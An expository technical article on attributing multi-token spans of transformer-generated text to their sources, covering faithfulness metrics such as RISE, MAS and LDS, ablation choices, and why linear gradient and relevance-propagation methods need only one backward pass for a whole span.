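# Efficient Attribution for Multi-Token Spans Generated by Transformers

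## What does it mean to explain a span of generated text?

Token attribution methods explain a language model's output by scoring how much each earlier piece of text contributed to a piece the model generated. If a model summarises a contract and one sentence of the summary looks wrong, token attribution can point to the clause that led to it. Researchers designed most of these methods to explain a single token, which is a word or a fragment of a word, but people usually want an explanation of something longer, such as a sentence, a function in a program, or a chain of reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. Applying a single-token method to each of those tokens can be very slow because of how the models compute.

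### How a transformer generates text

A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a given text. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is very likely to come first, and once it has been appended, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next token. Even in this two-token answer, the second token depends on the first as well as on the question. GPT, Claude and Llama are all decoder-only models, meaning that they generate tokens one at a time and predict each one only from the tokens to its left.

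The usual network for the job is the transformer. It represents each token by a vector, a list of $D$ numbers, and sends the vectors through $L$ layers one after another. Both figures can be large. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, give 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The vector at a token's position starts as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token. Each layer then adds one vector from its attention block and another from its feed-forward block. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ is

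$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{h}, \qquad x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

where $a_i^{h}$ is the output of attention head $h$, one of $H$ that work side by side in the layer, and FFN is the feed-forward block. (A normalisation step also rescales the vector before each block.)

Attention moves information between positions. For the token at position $i$, a head compares the vector there with the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the comparisons into attention weights $\alpha_{i,j}$, which are positive and sum to one. The head also multiplies the vector at $j$ by learned matrices to get a value vector $v_j$, the content that position $j$ can pass on. Its output is the weighted sum

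$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j .$$

The weight fixes how much passes from $j$ to $i$, and the value vector fixes what passes. The value vector depends on $j$ alone, so every later position receives the same $v_j$ and only the weight in front of it differs. (Textbooks often apply the last of the matrices after the sum. The result is the same.)

The feed-forward block expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to $D$ numbers, working on each position separately. An earlier token can therefore influence a later one only through attention, and whatever attention carries over has to travel in the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions. The path can be indirect. A name in the first paragraph may affect the vector at a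 token in the third, and a head two layers up then passes that information to the answer. After the last layer, one more matrix and the softmax function turn the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

### Scoring a finished text in one pass

Generation is sequential because each step needs the token that the previous step produced. Programs save computation by caching the vectors that attention needs from earlier positions, so each step sends only the newest token through the layers. Once the text is complete, all its tokens are known and each prediction uses only the tokens before it, so the hardware can compute all positions in parallel. At each position, the model gives a probability for the token that came next.

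Feeding a model the actual text in this way, in place of its own fresh guesses, is teacher forcing. The name comes from training, where the model always receives the correct history before it predicts the next word. One forward pass, meaning one run of the text through all the layers, gives the probability of every token in it. The probability of a whole answer $Y$ after an input $X$ is the product of the token probabilities, or in logarithms

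$$\log p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the whole answer has probability 0.36. If deleting a sentence from the input lowers the second token's probability to 0.1, the probability of the same answer falls to 0.045, an eighth of what it was, which shows that the sentence mattered. Removing, masking or replacing a piece of text and measuring the change in this way is called ablation. It takes one pass per altered text, regardless of the answer's length.

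### One answer, two places in the text

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses a paragraph about an American football game as an example. In one sentence, the kicker Neil Rackers scores a 27-yard field goal, and in a later one he scores from 21 and 25 yards. When asked how long his shortest field goal was, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered 21 yards and added that he had made three in total, of 27, 21 and 25 yards.

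That closing list of distances is the *target span*, the contiguous run of generated tokens to be explained. The *sources* are the units of earlier text that receive scores, and they can be tokens, sentences or whole passages. With sentences as sources, a good attribution of the list gives high scores to the two field-goal sentences and low scores to the touchdowns around them. Attributing each token separately gives more scattered results, and no single token has the same explanation as the whole list. The token "27" should be attributed to the first field-goal sentence, and "21" and "25" to the second. The commas and the "and" depend more on grammar than on what happened in the game.

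The same example shows why attention weights cannot simply be read as an explanation of the generated text. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged the weights over that text, one head in layer 19 put high weight on exactly the three distances in the paragraph, but two others, in layers 6 and 25, put high weight on seemingly unrelated words.

Formally, a token attribution method is a function that takes the model, the input $X$, the sources and the generated sequence $Y$, and returns one number per source. The number should reflect influence, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues give influence a testable meaning: a source influenced $Y$ if removing it would lower the probability of generating $Y$. How well a method's scores match what actually influenced the output is its faithfulness, which researchers usually test by ablation. If the target is a span in the middle of a response, then $X$ includes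 everything before the span, the opening of the response too. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the quantity to explain as

$$p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}),$$

the probability of response tokens $i$ to $j$ given the context $C$, the query $Q$ and the response so far.

Because of that last condition, some of the credit that belongs to the paragraph can go to the model's own words. By the time Phi-3.5-mini reached the list, its answer already contained "21 yards". The model could copy the 21 from its own previous sentence, so deleting the field-goal sentence from the paragraph might barely lower the probability of that token. This is a minor problem in a two-sentence answer, but a long chain of reasoning can absorb most of the credit.

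Answers often seem to depend on only a few scattered sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a context of 98 sentences and asked it about the weather in Antarctica. Two of the sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. They also found, across news summaries and question answering, that often only a small number of sentences mattered to a given statement, even in long contexts.

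### Influence and support

Researchers use the word "attribution" for two different things. *Contributive* attribution identifies the text that caused a model to generate a statement, while *corroborative* attribution identifies text that supports the statement, as a citation does. The terms come from Worledge, Shen and colleagues' *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023), where contributive attribution meant finding the training documents that led the model to produce an output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the text in the model's context. Token attribution, as defined above, is contributive.

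A contributive method and a citation search often pick out the same sentence, which makes them easy to confuse. They give different results when the model makes a mistake. The sentence with the 27-yard field goal also mentions an 11-yard touchdown pass. If the model had confused the two plays and answered "11 yards", a citation search would find nothing in the paragraph to support the answer. A contributive method should identify the sentence with the pass, so a reader could see what went wrong. The results also differ when a model answers from what it learned in training. The context may contain a passage that supports the claim but that the model didn't use. A citation search would find that passage, but its contributive scores should be close to zero.

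*LAQuer* (2025), by Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, is a good example of corroborative work. One of its examples is a model's sentence claiming that consumers deserve to know what they are eating and that labels on genetically modified food could reduce confusion and distrust. An NBC News article supports the first claim, and a STAT News article supports the second. A reader can highlight only the first claim, and the system returns the passage that supports it. This is useful for checking facts, but it does not explain why the model wrote the sentence. Worledge and colleagues similarly argue that citations in general do little to explain a model's behaviour and so are of limited help in correcting it.

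A high contributive attribution score means that a passage influenced the output, but the passage may be false or the model may have misread it. Contributive attribution is therefore not the better tool for a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true. Combining it with a check of whether the passage supports the claim can work better than either method alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the text that led to it does not also support it, and they found that giving a model the contributing sentences can greatly improve its ability to check its own statements.

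### Long spans and the per-token loop

Spans matter more than they did a few years ago because models now generate so much text before reaching a result. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made it normal to produce thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before the answer. Models that work as agents also generate edits to existing code and tool calls, which are structured requests to run a search or a program. A single token of an edit may be only a bracket or half a variable name, whereas the programmer wants to know which part of the request or codebase led to the whole edit. Hirsch and colleagues argue similarly for prose that a sentence often contains several facts, a reader may care about only one, and nobody can predict which. They therefore let the reader highlight anything from a single word to the entire output.

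The obvious way to explain a span with a method built for single tokens is the *per-token loop*, which runs the method once for each token of the target span and then averages or sums the scores. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the work this takes in terms of the context length $N$, which includes the input, reasoning and answer, and the target span's length $M$. If explaining one token takes work proportional to $N$, the loop takes work proportional to $M \cdot N$. The work also depends on the vector width $D$ and the number of layers $L$, since each position has a vector of $D$ numbers in each layer.

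Suppose a model is given 7,000 tokens of context and generates $M = 1{,}000$ more, for a total of $N = 8{,}000$. Teacher forcing scores all 1,000 generated tokens in a single forward pass over the text. A method that needs a separate pass for each target token runs 1,000 passes, the first over 7,000 tokens and the last over 7,999, and sends about 7.5 million token positions through all $L$ layers. Generating the span with the cache sent each of roughly 8,000 positions through the layers once, so the explanation processes more than 900 times as many positions as the generation. If one pass takes a second, the 1,000 passes take almost 17 minutes.

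Some methods need many passes for each target token. The widely used Integrated Gradients method averages the model's gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input) at a series of points between a blank input and the real one. With 20 points per target token, the 1,000 passes become 20,000, each followed by a backward computation. Pan and colleagues say that explaining a single 5,000-token generation this way could take more than ten hours. Other methods avoid the repeated runs by storing the model's internal vectors from one forward pass, but they still repeat the scoring $M$ times when they explain the tokens one by one.

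## How can one tell whether an attribution is faithful?

There are no known correct attribution scores to check a method against. Human judgement is not enough, because a highlighted sentence can look relevant without having influenced the model. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they remove the sources that a method ranked highly and measure how much less probable the generated text becomes. They also plant evidence in the input and check whether the method identifies it.

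### Deleting sources from the top down

The most common measure is the deletion score from RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018 to test explanations of image classifiers. In the text version, the experimenter ranks the sources by attribution score and removes them cumulatively, highest first. After each removal, teacher forcing gives the probability of the original target span. If the ranking is faithful, the sources that mattered go first and the probability falls early. With $f_k$ for the probability after step $k$ of $G$ steps, Pan and colleagues define the score as

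$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} f_k ,$$

which approximates the area under the curve of probability against amount deleted. Lower is better.

Suppose an input has four sentences: (A) The expedition had twelve members. (B) The expedition left in spring. (C) The expedition travelled north. (D) A newspaper paid for the expedition. Someone asks when the expedition left and in which direction, and the model answers "In spring, heading north", with a probability of 0.84. Removing B, which gives the season, lowers the probability of that answer to 0.20. Removing C, which gives the direction, lowers it to 0.28, and removing both lowers it to 0.04. Removing A or D makes no difference. One attribution method ranks the sentences B, C, A, D and another ranks them A, D, C, B.

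| Sentences removed | Good ranking (B, C, A, D) | Bad ranking (A, D, C, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Averaging the last four rows gives a RISE score of 0.08 for the good ranking and 0.50 for the bad one.

Details of the calculation vary. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, test attribution in models that read images as well as text. They first rescale the curve so that it runs from 1 for the intact input to 0 for the fully deleted one:

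$$r_k = \min_{j \le k} \frac{f_j - f_G}{f_0 - f_G} .$$

The minimum stops the curve from rising if a later deletion makes the text more probable. They then compute the area with the trapezoidal rule, which also counts the starting point. In the example, the good curve becomes 1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, with an area of 0.175, and the bad one becomes 1, 1, 1, 0.3, 0, with an area of 0.70. The same two rankings got 0.08 and 0.50 under the other definition, so RISE scores from different papers are not comparable.

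Yuan and colleagues also report insertion, which starts from the fully deleted input and restores sources from the top of the ranking, so a higher area is better. Insertion shows how far the top sources suffice on their own, whereas deletion shows whether the model needed them. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that restoring the most important features leaves the same input as removing all the others, so insertion is the deletion test with the ranking reversed. The bad ranking above is the good one reversed (A and D are interchangeable), so the good ranking has an insertion score of 0.70.

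### Checking the size of the scores

RISE depends only on the order of the scores. A method could give all four sentences nearly the same score and still do perfectly, as long as B and C came out slightly ahead. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which Walker, Simon and colleagues published in 2024, adds a penalty for scores of the wrong size. At each step it compares the rescaled probability $r_k$ with $m_k$, the share of the total attribution that belongs to the sources still in place. In Yuan and colleagues' version, MAS is the area under the curve

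$$z_k = \min\big(1,\; r_k + |r_k - m_k|\big),$$

and lower is again better. Suppose a method gives B a score of 0.8, C a score of 0.2, and A and D nothing. After the removal of B, 0.2 of the attribution and 0.2 of the rescaled probability remain. There is no penalty, and MAS equals RISE at 0.175. If another method gives B, C, A and D scores of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, its RISE is the same. But 0.72 of its attribution remains after the first step, and its MAS is 0.475.

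MAS gives odd results when sources work together. Deleting C alone would lower the rescaled probability by 0.7, almost as much as deleting B alone, but the scores with the best possible MAS give C only 0.2. This is because B is deleted first, leaving little probability for C's deletion to remove. Scores of 0.53 for B and 0.47 for C, which are proportional to their separate effects, have a worse MAS of 0.24.

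Pan and colleagues' appendix gives a different formula, which uses the share of attribution already removed instead of the share remaining. That formula would give the largest penalties to the best attributions, and it doesn't fit their results. In one test their method has a RISE of 0.033 and a MAS of 0.128, so the penalty is below 0.1, but the printed formula could not give a penalty below about 0.49 for such a curve. They almost certainly computed MAS with the share remaining, as Yuan and colleagues do and as *FRInGe* (2026) does for image classifiers.

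### Predicting what a removal will do

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two other measures, both in *ContextCite* and in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. The top-$k$ log-probability drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring sources at once:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k \text{ sources}).$$

A larger drop is better. In the expedition example, the top-1 drop is $\log(0.84/0.20)$, or about 1.4, for the good ranking and zero for the bad one. The measure is easy to interpret, since a drop of 1.4 means the answer became about four times less probable. But it ignores the order of the sources above the cut-off and everything below it.

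The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. Park and colleagues invented it to evaluate methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. The experimenter draws random ablations $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(m)}$, each a list of ones and zeros in which $v_i = 1$ means that source $i$ stays. If $\tau_i$ is the attribution score of source $i$, the predicted result of an ablation is the sum of the scores of the sources that stay, $\hat f(v) = \sum_i \tau_i v_i$. The actual result $f(v)$ is the probability of the target span after the ablation. LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the two:

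$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v^{(1)}), \dots, f(v^{(m)})\},\; \{\hat f(v^{(1)}), \dots, \hat f(v^{(m)})\}\big).$$

For example, four ablations might leave sentences ABC, BD, AC and AD in place, with actual probabilities of 0.84, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.04. The method that gave B 0.8 and C 0.2 predicts 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which is the right order, so its LDS is 1. If the method with the bad ranking gave A, D, C and B scores of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, it would predict 0.70, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75, and its LDS would be −0.4.

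LDS can also check a single attribution. *ContextCite* suggests holding back a few ablations and testing whether the scores predict their effects before trusting the result.

### Finding planted evidence

With synthetic tasks, researchers can know in advance which part of the input holds the answer. Pan and colleagues use RULER, a benchmark that hides sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" in a long run of unrelated essays. If $S_{gt}$ is the set of tokens in the planted sentences and $S_{top}$ the 10% of input tokens with the highest scores, then

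$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{|S_{top} \cap S_{gt}|}{|S_{gt}|}.$$

A random ranking would recover about 10% of the evidence. The maximum can be below 100%, because the evidence may not fit into the top tenth. In an input of 1,024 tokens, the top tenth is 102 tokens. If eight planted sentences took up 120 tokens, even a perfect ranking would recover only 85% of those tokens. Tasks with more evidence can therefore have lower recovery rates for reasons unrelated to the attribution method.

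Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, measure something slightly different with arithmetic word problems. Their method, CAGE, traces influence through a model's intermediate steps. To test it, they insert the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of a problem and treat all the original sentences as the ground truth, $GT$. Their attribution coverage is the fraction of these sentences whose share $r_j$ of the total attribution lies within 50% of an equal share:

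$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{|GT|}\sum_{j \in GT} \mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2\,|GT|} \le r_j \le \frac{3}{2\,|GT|}\right).$$

With three original sentences, each must receive between a sixth and a half of the attribution. Coverage shows whether a method missed part of the problem, but it is a weak test of faithfulness. It would still be perfect if each of the three sentences received one sixth of the attribution and the distractors received the remaining half. Coverage also assumes that the model relied on every relevant sentence about equally. In the expedition example, the scores of 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C have the best possible MAS and a coverage of zero, while the nearly flat scores have a poor MAS and perfect coverage.

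### Choices that matter for long spans

When the target is long, the experimenter has to decide which part of the generated text the probability covers. If it covers only the final answer and the reasoning stays in place, deleting the input may barely change it, because the model can copy from its own earlier words, as in the field-goal example.

Pan and colleagues, like Yuan and colleagues, therefore measure the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. This makes the test sensitive to the input again, but it also counts sources that influenced only an abandoned line of reasoning. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the rival methods explained only the answer tokens, while the test also covered the reasoning, which probably helps a method that traces credit back through the reasoning. Pan and colleagues also discarded the rivals' scores on generated tokens and rescaled the rest,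 so only the ranking within the input mattered. A method that wrongly put 95% of its attribution on the reasoning could still do well if it ranked the input tokens correctly.

Length causes a numerical problem as well. If the tokens of a 1,000-token span have a typical probability of 0.90, their joint probability is about $10^{-46}$. A deletion that lowers the typical probability to 0.89 makes the whole span about 70,000 times less probable. On a curve of joint probability, almost any first deletion would look like a total collapse, and good and bad rankings would get nearly the same RISE score. Yuan and colleagues avoid this with a length-normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

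$$f = \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \log p(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right).$$

The geometric mean of the token probabilities would fall only from 0.90 to 0.89. However, averaging can hide a large change in one decisive token. If a deletion lowers the probability of a single token in a 100-token span from 0.9 to 0.001, the joint probability falls 900-fold but the geometric mean falls by only about 7%. Pan and colleagues describe their measure as a joint probability, but they report RISE scores of about 0.35 for solutions to competition mathematics problems. This is far too high for the raw joint probability of a long text, so presumably they also normalised it in some way.

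The main reason to remove tokens in larger steps is to save compute. Removing one token at a time from an 8,000-token input takes 8,000 forward passes. Pan and colleagues remove 5% of the input per step, which takes 20 passes at any length, and Yuan and colleagues also use at most 20 groups. But 5% of 8,000 tokens is 400 tokens. If the evidence is a 15-token sentence, it is removed in the same step whether a method ranks it at the very top or just inside the first 400 tokens. Large steps therefore make good methods harder to tell apart, especially on long inputs with little evidence. Walker and Ewetz remove one sentence per step, which suits methods that score sentences.

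Finally, methods differ in how they remove a source. Pan and colleagues replace its tokens with padding, the filler token that programs use to bring texts to equal length. Yuan and colleagues do the same for text and blur the regions of an image. Walker and Ewetz use end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text and so may carry a meaning of their own. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the sentence. The remaining text looks natural, but its meaning can change. If a text says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that he sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave the text intact and mask the attention, so that no head in any layer can attend to the source's positions. This requires access to the model's internals,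 but it introduces no foreign tokens and shifts no positions.

### Are ablated inputs too strange?

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) objects that ablation gives a language model unfamiliar input. The model learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, so an input with parts missing is out of distribution, meaning unlike what it saw in training. The probability of the answer may fall because the input is strange, even if the ablation removed nothing that the model had used.

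This objection applies more strongly to some measures than to others. In a deletion test with steps of 5%, more than half of the input is padding from the eleventh step on. LDS, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute it, removes each source with probability one half, so a typical ablation leaves about half of the text. The objection applies much less to a top-5 drop on a context of 98 sentences, which leaves 93 of them in place.

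The size of the removed unit matters too. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares the effects of the same deletions on different language models. The median agreement between models was 0.451 for deleted sentences but only 0.168 for deleted single words. Part of the difference may be noise, since deleting one word usually has a small effect, but a difference would also appear if each model reacted in its own way to a broken sentence. *ContextCite* also found lower LDS values for words than for sentences, and suggested that stronger dependencies between words might be one reason.

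Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh address this by generating fluent counterfactuals, altered inputs that still read like normal text. The attribution method ReAGent similarly replaces removed words with predictions from a second language model, RoBERTa, according to Walker and Ewetz. Fluent replacements leave no gaps in the text, but they add new information. If "spring" becomes "autumn" in the expedition text, the passage now supports a different answer, and the probability of "spring" may fall further than it would if the sentence were missing. The result also depends on which replacements the second model predicts.

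A more modest defence of ordinary ablation is that it damages the input in the same kind of way for every method being compared, so some of the distortion cancels out. Some remains, because a method can score well by ranking highest the tokens whose removal makes the text unreadable. Deletion scores are therefore better evidence of which method is more faithful than of how faithful each one is. This evidence is stronger when the methods rank the same under different kinds of removal.

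### Redundant and unused evidence

If the expedition text stated in two places that the party left in spring, removing either sentence alone would produce a top-1 drop close to zero, even though the model had used that evidence. LDS is also unreliable here, because a sum of scores cannot express that either sentence is enough. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their own linear method to fail when many sources contain the same information. Cumulative deletion works better, because a good ranking puts both copies near the top and the probability falls once both are gone. Insertion can reveal the evidence even sooner, since restoring one copy is enough to recover the season. MAS still adds a penalty, because removing the first copy removes half of the attribution without changing the probability.

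Planted evidence raises the opposite problem, since a model may not have used it. Pan and colleagues point out that recovery rates make sense only if the model used the evidence, and they compute them only on examples that the model answered correctly. A correct answer is good proof of use when the evidence is a random magic number, which the model has no other way to know. It is weaker proof for HotpotQA, which asks about Wikipedia facts, many of which a model may have learned in training. If the model answered from memory, a faithful method should give the supporting paragraph a low score, but the recovery rate would count this as a mistake. RISE and MAS do not require correct answers, and Yuan and colleagues report them separately for correct and incorrect ones.

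### Do removal tests favour removal methods?

Some attribution methods rely on ablation, the same operation used to test their scores. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes each source in turn and uses the fall in log-probability as that source's score, so it has the highest possible top-1 drop by construction. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses ablations both to train its method and to test it.

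If influence means the effect of removal, as it does for Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a method that measures this effect directly ought to do well on a removal test. Still, a method trained on masked attention may have partly learned how the model reacts to masking, which a test with another kind of removal could reveal. Deletion is a more independent check for methods that read the model's internal vectors and never remove anything. Pan and colleagues say their scores measure how much of a source's representation reaches the target span, which is not the same as a causal effect, and they use deletion tests to see whether the two agree.

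The advantage of removal methods does not always give them better scores in practice, either. In Pan and colleagues' main comparison, sentence-by-sentence ablation had worse RISE scores than the best existing vector-based method on every task. To save time, they gave all the tokens in a sentence the same score, which was one handicap for ablation.

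## Which methods must be rerun for every token of the span?

Gradient methods do not need to be rerun for every token, although published comparisons sometimes run them that way. An attribution method usually explains the log-probability of one token, but for a span it can explain the sum of all the tokens' log-probabilities. If the method is linear in its target, one run on this sum gives exactly the same scores as explaining each token separately and adding the results, whatever the length of the span. Other methods take an absolute value or a norm for each target token before adding, so a single run gives different scores from separate runs.

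### One backward pass for the whole span

Gradients in a language model measure the effect of small changes to the embeddings of the source tokens. If $F$ is the log-probability of the target span, $p_t$ is the probability of its $t$-th token given everything before it, and $e_j$ is the embedding of source token $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_j} = \frac{\partial}{\partial e_j} \sum_{t=1}^{M} \log p_t = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial e_j},$$

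because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The per-token loop computes the right-hand side term by term, with $M$ backward passes. The left-hand side takes only one. Teacher forcing gives all $M$ log-probabilities in a single forward pass, the program adds them up, and backpropagation works back from the total through each operation in the network once. Where two target tokens depend on the same intermediate vector, their gradients add up at that vector and continue as one.

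The gradient for a token is a vector of $D$ numbers, which a method must still reduce to a single score. Gradient×Input, a common choice, takes the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding. This step is also linear in the gradient, so the final scores match those of the loop too. Dividing $F$ by $M$, or using the span's probability instead of its log-probability, multiplies every score by the same positive number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

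Integrated Gradients averages gradients between a baseline input $e'$ and the real input $e$:

$$\text{IG}_j(F) = (e_j - e'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)}{\partial e_j}\, d\alpha .$$

The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so this method is also linear in $F$. A program approximates the integral with a fixed number of points. With 20 points and a 1,000-token span, a single run takes 20 gradient computations, while the loop takes 20,000. A longer span needs no extra points to match the loop, because the single run's numerical error equals the sum of the loop's errors with the same points.

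This equality holds even though span tokens are also context for later span tokens. When the loop explains the fifth token of a span, for instance, it may move the first four from baseline to real input along with the rest of the context. A single run can move the whole text together, because the probability of the fifth token depends only on the positions before it and isn't affected by changes to later ones.

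Pan and colleagues nevertheless use the loop to extend their baseline methods to long outputs, attributing each output token separately and averaging the results. Their complexity analysis lists gradient-based saliency among the methods that work token by token. Their estimate of ten hours for Integrated Gradients on 5,000 tokens, or about seven seconds per token, comes from this loop. A single run on the summed log-probability has to process the full text, so it might take two or three times as long as the average run in the loop. It would still finish in well under a minute, if it fits into memory.

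In Pan and colleagues' tests, the loop makes the linear methods look slower but should not make them look less faithful, since its average is the single-run score divided by $M$. This objection does not apply to the paper's headline speed comparison, which is with a method based on proximity scores, and these are not linear.

Other researchers already use the sum. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer depended on the same words of the question as the answer itself. They attributed more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations, using the log-probability of the whole text as the target. With 25 Integrated Gradients points and an explanation of 400 tokens, their maximum length, the sum needs 25 gradient computations and a loop over the tokens would need 10,000. The gradient baseline in *Learning to Attribute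 with Attention* uses the same target, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that gradients still take significant extra computation and memory compared with generating the text.

### Starting relevance from several outputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it divides up a quantity called relevance instead of computing a true gradient. It usually starts with the logit of a generated token, which is the model's raw score for that token before the final softmax. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. If $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{ji}$ is the weight from $j$ to unit $i$ in the next layer, the basic rule is

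$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{a_j w_{ji}}{\sum_k a_k w_{ki}}\, R_i .$$

Suppose a unit received 6 from one input and 4 from another. If one target token gives the unit a relevance of 5, the inputs get 3 and 2. If a second target token gives it a relevance of 10, they get 6 and 4. Starting from both tokens at once gives the unit a relevance of 15, which splits into 9 and 6, the sums of the separate results. The results match because the fractions depend only on activations from the forward pass, and teacher forcing fixes those for the whole text.

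Transformers need additional rules because attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the weights as constants, so all the relevance flows through the values. This leaves out the influence that tokens have on the weights. For example, in a question about when an expedition left, "when" may direct attention to "spring" without adding to the content that attention carries over.

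Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split the relevance equally between the weights and the values. The weights' half then has to pass back through the softmax that produced them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the rule for this step from Gradient×Input. Let $x_i$ be the raw attention score for position $i$, $s_i$ the resulting weight, and $g_i$ the gradient at that weight, so that $R(s_i) = s_i g_i$. The derivative of $s_j$ with respect to $x_i$ is $s_i(1 - s_i)$ if $i = j$ and $-s_j s_i$ otherwise, which gives

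$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j g_j \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i} = x_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big).$$

The bracket compares a weight's relevance with the share it would have if relevance were proportional to the weights. If the two are equal, the raw score gets no relevance. Relevance then passes from the raw scores to the vectors that the head compared, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains step by step.

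Normalisation multiplies each component of a vector by a factor that depends on the whole vector. AttnLRP treats this factor as a constant, so each component keeps the relevance it received.

All these rules are linear in the incoming relevance, so they can run as a single backward pass with modified gradients at the nonlinear steps. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes this as $R = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$, where $z$ is a single output number and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. If $z$ is the sum of the logits of all the tokens in a span, one pass gives the attribution for the whole span. Achtibat and colleagues say AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

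However, the sum of the logits is a different target from the sum of the log-probabilities. When the model is almost certain of a token, small changes barely affect its log-probability, so the token adds almost nothing to the summed gradient, but its logit can still be large. Starting from logits could therefore give the predictable commas in the list of field-goal distances as much influence on the scores as the distances. Weighting the tokens at the start can correct this without extra passes.

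Some applications need a separate pass for each token because they use the attributions during generation, when the later tokens do not exist yet and there is no full span to sum over. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) use AttnLRP to make a model rely more on an image or recording while it generates text. At each step, they start from one logit and adjust the model's stored vectors before the next step.

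### When summing first changes the answer

A method needs separate gradients for each target token if it applies a nonlinear step to each token's gradients or scores before summing. Such steps include taking absolute values or a norm, setting negative values to zero, and rescaling each token's scores to sum to one. For example, if a source's gradient is +3 for one target token and −3 for another, the gradients sum to 0 but their absolute values sum to 6, which can't be computed from the summed gradient alone.

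Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) give an example where this matters in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*. In their prompt, Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL, and is a lawyer, and the target is that he enjoys "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". They score the parts of the prompt with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each part over different orders of adding them. The last two columns below add up their scores for the three hobbies.

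| Part of the prompt | Golf | Hiking | Cooking | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 2.23 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 | 1.32 |
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 1.18 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.54 |

"Lawyer" matters most by the plain sum, while "Palm Coast" hardly matters. "Palm Coast" ranks first by absolute values, and "lawyer" drops to fourth. The city made golf much more likely and hiking much less likely, and these two effects nearly cancel in the plain sum.

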